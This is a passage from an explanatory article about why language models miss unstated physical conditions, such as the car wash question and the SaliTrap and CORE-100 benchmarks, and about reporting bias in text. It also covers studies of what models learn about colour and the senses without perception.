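Some capable models missed many of the questions in the top row. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%.

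### Whether the answer follows the condition

A model could get the car wash question right by always preferring to drive. A researcher can test for this by removing the hidden condition, for example by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the better choice. HOB included changed versions like this, but many also differed from the originals in other ways.

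Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which the two versions differ by a few words at most. One scenario replaces a couch with a lamp, which someone can carry. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the best choice in each version.

Take the probability that a model chooses the option the condition calls for, such as driving. Call it p(active) when the condition applies and p(removed) when it doesn't. Selectivity is the difference:

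S = p(active) − p(removed).

For GPT-5.4, S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always drives would have S = 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would get every question with a hidden condition right. A perfect model would have S = 1. The ten models ranged from 0.41 to 0.88, and the human raters scored 0.87. Here are some of the results, rounded:

| | p(active) | p(removed) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
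| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

All ten models applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Tests that include only questions with a hidden condition therefore overstate how well models do. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on those questions but 80.5% when the other versions of the questions counted equally. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it came fourth on selectivity because it sometimes applied conditions that weren't there.

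The models still did worst on conditions that require an object to be present. Across the models, p(active) was 0.73 for these conditions and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average, even though the car has to be there.

The human score is inflated because scenarios stayed in the test only if the raters agreed on them. The raters were also trained and paid by the hour, unlike the 10,000 people who answered Opper's question by pressing a button. Calling DeepSeek V4 Pro's result "above human level" would be too strong. But V4 Pro accepted only text when it was released, so its score is good evidence that a model doesn't need images to take account of unstated physical conditions.

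### Missing knowledge or outweighed knowledge

A model that recommends walking may lack the knowledge that a car wash needs a car, or it may have that knowledge but give the short distance more weight. The distance curves fit the second explanation, since every model leaned further towards driving for the car wash than for coffee. However, word association could produce the same shift, because "car" makes "drive" more likely in most sentences, whether or not the model represents the need to bring the car.

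Better evidence comes from changing the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of several conditions. With no extra instructions, the model never recommended driving. Facts about the user, including that the car was a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, raised the success rate to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised it to 85% without adding any facts. The model's task statement was about getting the car there in all 17 successful answers and about the person in the three failures.

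So Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out the condition but usually answered without doing so. When Jo replied to its original wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected 95% of them. That question gives away the answer, but it would not help a model that did not know what a car wash does. Similarly, models fail to retrieve some facts they have stored, and they recognise some categories but don't apply them when answering other questions.

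Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue for the same explanation using a broader test, SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 requests contains an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, objected to the impossible step only 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. More numbers in a request made failure more likely. The researchers selected requests that models tended to fail, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

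Models often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the impossible step by itself. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time, which shows that they had the knowledge in cases where they had already mentioned the problem. It doesn't show whether they had it when they did the whole calculation without expressing doubt. Such cases made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek R1's.

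A model's score also depends on whether the question includes the correct response as an option. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, where it chose between two actions, one of them right. On SaliTrap, where it had to object unprompted, it succeeded 14.4% of the time. Together, these results favour the view that capable models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. Missing knowledge remains possible for weaker models, and for requests in which models never raise the problem.

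### What prompts and newer models have changed

If models have knowledge they don't use, the right instructions might bring it out. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible made models object to impossible requests much more often. But all their requests were impossible, so the test couldn't show whether the instruction also made models object to sensible ones.

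Li and colleagues checked for that kind of side effect by trying three general instructions on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly raised selectivity, by 0.04. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions its goal required, the share of HOB questions it got right on all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed how often GPT-5.4 respected real conditions, but the model applied absent ones more often. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that a key resource was missing cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

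Instructions that work alone can also fail in a real product. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 with the situation-and-task instructions. When the same instructions sat inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching app, it succeeded between 0% and 30% of the time, depending on the user's profile. The app's prompt told the model to lead with specifics. In one reply it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and only afterward reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash, too late to change its answer.

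Newer models have improved unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly all ten times in Opper's test, while every older Claude model tested was wrong every time. But in Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of the 49 models that voted still chose walking.

The car wash question is now a worse test because it is famous. In another Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web, recommended taking the car and cited the AI car wash test in its explanation. Pairing the question with one about a gift card partly guards against this, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will recommend driving in both cases.

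## Reporting bias and the ordinary facts that text leaves out

Hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, because readers already know it. Writers leave out most ordinary facts for the same reason, so a model that learns from text gets a skewed sample of the world. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme called this problem reporting bias, meaning the gap between how often something occurs and how often people write about it.

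In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases like "my eyes" outnumbered phrases like "my spleen" by about 390 to 1, though nearly everyone has both.

### Why writers leave out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore call a yellow pencil "a pencil" and a blue one "a blue pencil". If somebody mentioned "a man with two legs", listeners would wonder why the legs mattered.

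Writers also choose what interests readers, so even unusual facts can go unreported. Reports of a forest fire mention the homes it destroyed but rarely the chipmunks it killed. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a scratch on the left bicep may be less common than pregnancy, but people write about pregnancy far more.

Their figures on crashes show how large the effect can be. In 2006 the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often, with about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 2.7 per motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but that is true of both kinds of crash.

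### How the skew works

Let p(v) be the true share of things that have some value v, such as the share of sheep that are black. Let m(v) be the chance that a writer who mentions such a thing also mentions the value. The share of v among all the mentions is then

s(v) = p(v) × m(v) / (the sum of p(u) × m(u) over all values u).

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Colour | True share of sheep | Chance that a writer mentions the colour | Product | Share of colour mentions |
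|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5% | 30% | 0.01500 | 76% |
| White | 95% | 0.5% | 0.00475 | 24% |

White sheep are 19 times as common as black ones, but writers are 60 times as likely to mention a sheep's color when it is black as when it is white. Sheep are therefore described as black more often than as white, by 60 to 19. A model that copied this ratio would estimate that about three in four sheep are black.

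The proportions alone can't reveal the mistake, because they would be the same if 76% of sheep really were black and writers mentioned the colour of black and white sheep at the same rate. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, since it would increase both counts in the same proportion.

Reporting bias differs from rarity. A rare fact, such as a minor composer's birthplace, may appear in only two documents, but those documents may be accurate, and a model would probably learn the fact if there were more of them.

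Social stereotypes are a different case. If many writers believe that red-haired people are hot-tempered and write stories accordingly, the text matches their belief, but the belief is wrong. With sheep, writers know that most are white. A model that worked out what writers take for granted would get the colour of sheep right, but it would also learn the stereotype about red hair.

### What smaller models did with skewed text

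Seven years after Gordon and Van Durme's paper, Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether language models had the same problem. They used published American statistics to estimate how often people do or undergo 20 things, from breathing to being murdered. They then compared these figures with counts from web text and with the scores that models gave to words in blanks such as "The person is ___". Here are two of the 20, each as a share of the total:

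| | Real life | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 24% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Being murdered (including "killed") | Almost 0% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, partly corrected the bias by giving breathing more weight than the text did, but they exaggerated murder more than the text did. Over all 20 items, the models' scores were further from real life than the web counts were. The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because filling in "The person is ___" doesn't require estimating how often something happens. A model that ranks "dead" above "breathing" is probably right about which word a writer would use.

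#### The colours of 521 objects

Colour makes a cleaner test because researchers can ask people what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) built CoDa, the Color Dataset, by asking online workers to rate how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as shirts.

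Writers mention an object's colour less often when readers can guess it, as reporting bias predicts. In Google's counts of phrases from books, a colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions for objects with one typical colour, 9.7% for those with a few, and 20.3% for those with none. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

Paik and colleagues then asked 14 text-only models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The models' rankings of colours correlated more strongly with the counts from books (about 0.63) than with people's ratings (about 0.4), which is good evidence that the models' errors came from the text.

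The evidence that models do worse on objects with one typical colour is weaker. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.40 for these objects and 0.43 for those with no typical colour. This correlation also depends on how a model ranks colours that an object never has, such as whether a carrot is more likely to be blue or pink.

#### Images or captions

CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, did better than the text-only models in the same study. Paik and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' vectors and tested them on new objects, and the correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for RoBERTa. But captions are a different kind of writing from books and web pages, so CLIP might have beaten the text-only models even without the pictures.

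Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, tried to separate the two explanations. Their dataset, ViComTe (Visual Commonsense Tests), covers the colour, shape, material and size of things, and which things appear together. They took most of it from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people had labelled in detail. Its colour data had a correlation of 0.64 with CoDa, against 0.33 for colour data from Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, for example, the most frequent colour for penguins is blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

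The main comparison was between BERT and Oscar, a vision-language model based on BERT. After the researchers had tuned the prompts for each model, the models named the most common value this often:

| | BERT | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| Shape | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Material | 45.2% | 66.2% |

Images made almost no difference to judgements of relative size, and both models were poor at predicting which things appear together. Oscar had an advantage because its training data included Visual Genome. CLIP was not trained on Visual Genome, but it did about as well as Oscar when both used a simple classifier.

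Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of BERT on Oscar's captions without the images. It was better at colour than the ordinary BERT, and Oscar was better still when compared with CoDa, so part of the gain came from training on captions and part from the images. Another copy of BERT, trained to imitate Oscar's outputs on captions, nearly matched Oscar without training on images. All the models, including those trained on images, still agreed more closely with the colours given in Wikipedia than with those given by people.

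### What changed with much larger models

Paik and colleagues had concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did no better. But the models in these studies were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test on text models with up to 540 billion parameters. They gave each model five examples, followed by a prompt such as "most bananas have the color". These are some of the results, with outside estimates of GPT-3's sizes:

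| | Parameters | Correct colour, all objects | Correct colour, objects with one typical colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts alone | – | 36.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 32.3% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
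| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Google's PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Up to Curie, larger versions of GPT-3 agreed more closely with both the books and people. From Curie to Davinci, agreement with people kept rising but agreement with the books stopped rising. A model that only memorised which colour words appear next to which objects wouldn't show this pattern.

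The remaining errors are also less serious than the scores suggest. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes on objects with one typical colour and found only one clear error, where PaLM said that picnic baskets are red. The others were answers such as yellow for mangoes, where CoDa's answer was orange.

This is strong evidence that text can teach a model the typical colours of common objects, but weaker evidence about how. The books are only a stand-in for the models' real training text, and Liu and colleagues note that large models may remember longer passages that state an object's colour. The correct answer would then have been in the text, but outside the phrases that the researchers counted.

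### How a model could correct for the bias

Text contains several kinds of evidence about ordinary facts that people seldom state directly:

- **What writers take for granted.** "Both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two legs, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually do. Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking for sentences like these. Predicting the next word rewards a model for learning from them, since "The banana was still" leads to "green" only if bananas later turn another colour.
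- **Generic statements.** Encyclopedias and children's books do state the obvious, as in "Sheep are white". Such a sentence describes the kind, not one unusual animal.
- **Categories.** Few people write about plumbers' spleens, but anatomy books say that people have spleens, and plumbers are people.
- **Silence.** If writers often mention a sheep but seldom its colour, the colour is probably either predictable or unimportant.

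Expressions of surprise can show what is ordinary, but early language models were poor at using this evidence. Shwartz and Choi tested whether models could pick the likelier outcome of an event, then added sentences that expressed surprise, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". If a model rated such a sentence as natural, that should have counted in favour of the ordinary outcome. The additions usually made the results worse, and the largest version of GPT-2 went from 61% to 60%. One problem was that the models often ignored the word "not".

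Later models are more sensitive to such wording. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3 Davinci about objects' colours without giving it examples, it gave the typical colour 55.5% of the time if the prompt said "most", 27.3% if it said "some" and 22.5% if it said "few". *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) tests whether models distinguish two kinds of generic statement. Aeroplanes have wings because of the kind of thing they are, but they merely tend to have passengers. Six older models seemed to make this distinction, but most of the effect vanished after the researchers controlled for how common each property is. With the same control, GPT-4's judgements of which statements were true still showed the distinction, while GPT-3.5's barely did.

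Researchers can test learning from indirect evidence more cleanly with grammar, because they can delete every direct example from a small training text. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". Models that had never seen such a phrase still learned the pattern to some extent, and they learned it better than other models learned a scrambled version that they had seen. The same experiment for bananas would remove every sentence that calls them yellow, which is much harder because so many other sentences imply that they are.

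### Where correction should fail

These clues mostly show what is typical and give little information about exact proportions. A reader can work out from stories that sheep are usually white, but not whether 5% or 1% of them are black. CoDa's accuracy scores test only the most typical colour, so a model can score well without knowing how common the other colours are.

*Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) includes a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overestimated the probability that a sheep is black, while a vision-language model gave more realistic proportions. This is a single example, and some of the overestimate probably comes from the idiom "black sheep," meaning a disreputable relative, rather than from writers' habit of remarking on sheep that are black.

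*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) ran a broader test, comparing models' answers with statistics on real populations, and found that the models did poorly overall. This is consistent with reporting bias, but some of these statistics have presumably been published, so there may be other causes too.

People sometimes treat the probability a model gives to a word as its estimate of how likely an event is. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that this works only if the training text reports events as often as they happen. It cites evidence that models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt specifies a fair coin. A model may state the right odds when asked about a coin and still produce the wrong mix of heads and tails, because predicting a word and estimating a frequency are different tasks.

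Reporting bias should be hardest to correct when text neither mentions a fact nor depends on it. Nobody could work out from novels and news how many people have a scratch on their left arm today. By contrast, so much writing depends on bananas being yellow that a large model will almost certainly learn it.

### Pictures show what captions omit

A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if people wouldn't think to mention it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested what image encoders learn about the usual colours of objects. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object (50 of them Pokémon characters), converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They then trained probes to predict each object's usual colour and tested them on kinds of object that the probes had not seen.

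Always guessing the most common colour would have been right 14% of the time. The probes were right 44% of the time with a mid-sized version of DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without any text, and 48% with the largest version. With the colours left in, the largest version reached 81%. The researchers also took an existing set of pictures that shows objects in both their usual colours and false ones, such as a blue strawberry, and turned it grey in the same way. The probes could recover the usual colour but not the false one.

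The encoders had therefore learned something about which objects tend to be yellow or green without any text. Photographs are a biased sample too, because people choose what to photograph. Paik and colleagues gave this as one reason for asking people about colours instead of counting them in pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that familiar facts, such as that chickens have two legs, can also mislead a model counting things in an unusual picture.

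Most vision-language models also depend on captions, which have their own reporting bias. People write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog" or "no parrots". In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how many captions in LAION, a collection of two billion web images with text, contain such information in a useful form. About 0.1% described where things were relative to each other, 0.1% mentioned something absent, 0.2% placed the scene before or after something, and 1.7% gave a count. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

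Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP, trained on different amounts of this data. With larger models and more data, performance improved slowly on counting but hardly at all on position, absence or time. They argue that colour is easier because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can combine what it learns from each, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike.

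The paper's title overstates the evidence, since the experiments on scale cover only one type of model. Several newer models did much better on questions about position. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, scored 98.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Questions about absence remained hard. When asked to choose the one true statement about what an object was not, GPT-4o scored 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing, and OpenAI's o1 scored 64.7%. People got all of these right. Both OpenAI models date from 2024, and nobody outside the company knows how much of their training data described what pictures lack.

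Giving caption writers better instructions can reduce the bias. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned pictures, two captions in 100 said what was absent and two referred to what came before or after. When the researchers asked for these details, 52 captions said what was absent and 44 referred to what came before or after.

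Further training LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training it on the same number of ordinary examples raised the score to 50.7%. The gain from the counting examples is small, but it came from changing what the captions and questions mentioned, without enlarging the model.

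## Knowledge of colour, touch and movement without senses

A text-only model could learn that bananas are yellow, and the colours of many other things, without learning that yellow looks more like orange than like blue. A learner could also know how all the colours relate to each other without knowing which colour bananas are. Experiments can test both kinds of knowledge.

Questions about colour can't test whether a model knows what seeing yellow is like. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she would learn something new on first seeing a ripe tomato. Yet before she left the room she could already say which colours look alike and what colour tomatoes are. A model's high score on such questions shows how much information about the senses words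 can carry, but it doesn't settle whether Mary would learn something new.

### How colour words line up with the colours people see

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared colour words in BERT and two similar text-only models with CIELAB, a map of how people see colour. CIELAB places each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances on the map correspond to the differences people see. To place words on it, the researchers used a survey in which 51 Americans had named each of 330 colour chips. They put "purple", for example, at the average position of the chips that people called purple.

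They then turned the distance d between two colours into a similarity score:

similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

Colours 10 units apart score 0.90, colours 50 apart score 0.08, and colours 100 apart score almost zero. The formula reflects the idea that once two colours are a certain distance apart, moving them further apart doesn't make them look any more different.

The researchers put each colour word into plain sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the vectors that each model computed for the word. For the 18 most common colour words, they compared the similarities between these vectors with the similarities between the colours on the map, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. BERT's best layer scored 0.24. If there are no ties, that means about 62% of pairs of similarities were in the same order for the model and the map, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers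 shuffled the positions of the colours on the map, the correlations were no longer significant.

The structure is there, but the match is loose. Simple models can find it too. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and tables of word counts scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

A second test gave more impressive results, but they are weaker evidence. Abdou and colleagues trained probes to predict a chip's coordinates from the vectors of the names people had given it. The probes explained about three-quarters of the variation beyond what they explained with shuffled coordinates. But a probe needs to learn only one position for each of the 18 names to place every chip by its mixture of names, and it could probably do that with arbitrary vectors. Word counts did nearly as well as BERT on this test.

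The first test also gives clues about where the structure comes from. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched the map less well than those that describe many different things. Plain statements like "the banana is yellow" gave no measurable advantage, although they seem the most informative. In a preliminary check, two early vision-language models did no better than the text-only ones.

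### Naming new colours from a few examples

A model might arrange colours correctly without being able to connect the arrangement to anything. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) used grids of text characters to show that GPT-3 could extend direction words to new positions. They ran the same kind of test on colours, writing each colour as an RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so (255, 0, 0) is red. The prompt listed the codes and names of basic colours and of various shades of red. The model then had to name colours such as navy blue from their codes.

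Tables of colour names and codes are all over the web, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole colour space, which gave "red" the code of some other colour but preserved the distances between colours. In another version they assigned names to codes at random. A model that relies on memorised codes should do well only with the true ones. A model that uses the relations among colours should do equally well after the rotation and badly with random codes. GPT-3's results for words it had not been shown were:

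| | True | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, first answer right | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours, one of three answers right | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Compass directions, first answer right | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Compass directions, one of three answers right | 60% | 61% | 9% |

This is good evidence against memorisation. None of the four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, got more than 11% of the colours right on the first answer.

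The scoring was generous, though. A model that answered "red" for "deep tuscan red" earned full credit, which helps explain how GPT-3 got 11% right with random codes. The difference between the columns, about 10 to 23 percentage points, is what GPT-3 gained from knowing how colours relate. Because RGB codes are also text, GPT-3 showed that it could match one set of symbols to another, which is a lesser ability than picking out a navy blue coat by sight.

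### Judging pitch, taste and other qualities

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. The six modalities come from three senses: sight (colours), taste, and hearing (pitch, loudness, spoken consonants and timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a flute playing the same note). Each prompt described the stimuli in writing and included three examples of human ratings.

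| | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The models' ratings also matched some finer details of human perception. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at 12 semitones, which is one octave. A map made from GPT-4's colour ratings showed the familiar colour wheel. For consonants, two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46, so the models' low score there is not a failure.

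The ranking in the table probably depends partly on how much of the answer each description gave away. The eight tones in the loudness test ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so the models could order them by comparing the numbers. The models received colours as hex codes, another way of writing RGB values, so they could partly calculate which were similar. For timbre, they received only the names of instruments and had to rely on what people write about how oboes and trumpets sound. The scores for pitch and consonants are harder to explain as memorisation, because Marjieh and colleagues had only recently collected those data.

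GPT-4 also named the 330 colour chips, given as hex codes, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). In Russian, GPT-4 used *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers used them for 29 and 26. It overused some words, such as "turquoise", which it chose for 46 chips and English speakers chose for 15. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while separate groups of English speakers scored about 0.75 against each other. The same hex code could fall into different categories in the two languages, as one would expect if the model learned its categories from how speakers of each language write.

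### What people born blind know about appearance

People who are blind from birth also learn about colour mainly from what others say and write. Philosophers from John Locke onward doubted that they could have coherent knowledge of it. Abdou and colleagues cite more recent research in which people born blind showed a striking grasp of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way, judging for example that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars are.

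In 2019 Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny tested what 20 adults born blind knew about the appearance of animals. The participants ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. They agreed substantially with sighted people on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people learned about animals by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can work out that it has fur.

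Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied later that year that language conveys more than it explicitly describes. They used word vectors learned from text to measure how similar the animals' names were, and found that these similarities helped predict the judgements of both blind and sighted people. Two animals' names can occur in similar contexts without anybody writing that the animals have similar skin. Kim, Elli and Bedny answered that an inference is still needed. A word vector contains no list of features, so a person or a program has to infer that two animals look alike from the fact that their names occur in similar contexts.

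The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, since both hold that language can teach appearance and that remembered descriptions are only part of how it does so. The colour result is also weaker evidence against learning from descriptions than it seems. Kim and her colleagues measured how easily sighted people can describe an animal's colour, but learning from descriptions depends on how often people mention it, and they seldom mention a colour that everyone can guess.

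Blind people's knowledge of how animals look and how colours relate is limited evidence about language models. It shows that people can learn these things without sight, but not that text is enough. Blind people can also touch a cat, hear a horse and ask questions, and they learn from a tiny fraction of the text that a model trains on.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range than colours and animals by using two published collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses (the usual five plus sensations inside the body) and through actions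 of five parts of the body. The two collections share 4,442 words, and the study used 18 scales in all.

They gave the words to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each, with nearly the same instructions that people had received. They asked how much "human beings" experience something instead of "to what extent do you experience" it, because the models kept replying to the original wording that they had no body.

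People don't agree perfectly about how much they smell a library, so a model can't be expected to either. Xu and colleagues therefore correlated every person's ratings with every other comparable person's, which gave a benchmark for each scale, and then correlated each run of each model with each person. They counted the comparisons in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other:

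| | Scales | Comparisons across four models | No evidence of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses (emotion, size, imageability and so on) | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 5 | 20 | 2 |

The decline is steep, and the test if anything favoured the models. A model's rating resembles an average of many opinions, while each person has quirks, so a model can agree with a typical person better than another person does. There were also far fewer pairs of people to compare for the senses (105 per scale) and for movement (196) than for the Glasgow scales (22,730), which makes a shortfall harder to detect.

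The models differed greatly, which the table doesn't show. GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the bottom two rows and for seven of the 16 in the top one. On sight, touch, and actions of the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. Representational similarity analysis gave similar results. For OpenAI's two models, the match with people was only slightly lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales (by 0.13 standard deviations) but much lower for movement (1.87). For Google's models, it was much lower for both the senses (2.46) and movement (2.24). "Not sensorimotor" is therefore a fair summary of three of these models but too strong for GPT-4, whose clear weaknesses were hearing, smell and most kinds of movement.

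The models' weakness on movement may come partly from the test. The people who rated movement saw a picture of the five body parts, whereas the models got a written description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left these ratings out of a similar comparison for that reason. The exact question matters too. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things with the hand and arm correlated with human ratings at 0.66, but the correlation was 0.88 on another collection, which asks about grasping things.

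### Whether images explain GPT-4's lead

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 on text alone. Google's Gemini and PaLM differ in the same way. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images helped, they should help most on scales that have something to do with sight. They measured how visual each scale is by its correlation with people's ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine, and 0.01 for taste. They then measured how much the newer model had improved on each scale:

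gain = z(r for the newer model) − z(r for the older model), where z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

Here r is a model's correlation with people's ratings, and z spreads out values of r near 1, where improvement is hardest. The degree to which a rating scale is visual accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains for OpenAI's pair (R² = 0.70) and 26% for Google's pair.

The 70% doesn't isolate the effect of images. The companies disclosed little about how they trained these models, and GPT-4 surely also differed from GPT-3.5 in its size, training text and later training. Any of these differences could have helped most on the scales where GPT-3.5 had the most room to improve. Its ratings of how pleasant things are, which isn't a visual quality, already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, so there was little left to gain.

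Several other results suggest that GPT-4's improvement did not come from images. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. This improvement was at least as large as the one for sight, although pictures contain little information about taste. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the average of the earlier models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste, and they credited its richer text. In tests by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models also came closer to people, although GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and internal sensations higher than people do.

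If a text-only model can match GPT-4, images weren't necessary for GPT-4's scores, though they may have contributed. Size and better text are at least as good an explanation.

### Rating a concept and describing it freely

Naming the sense in a rating task gives a strong hint. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what happens without that hint, using abstract words such as "justice". Psychologists have found that people connect such words to experience in consistent ways. When asked what "sympathy" brings to mind, someone might say "hug", "friends" or "joy".

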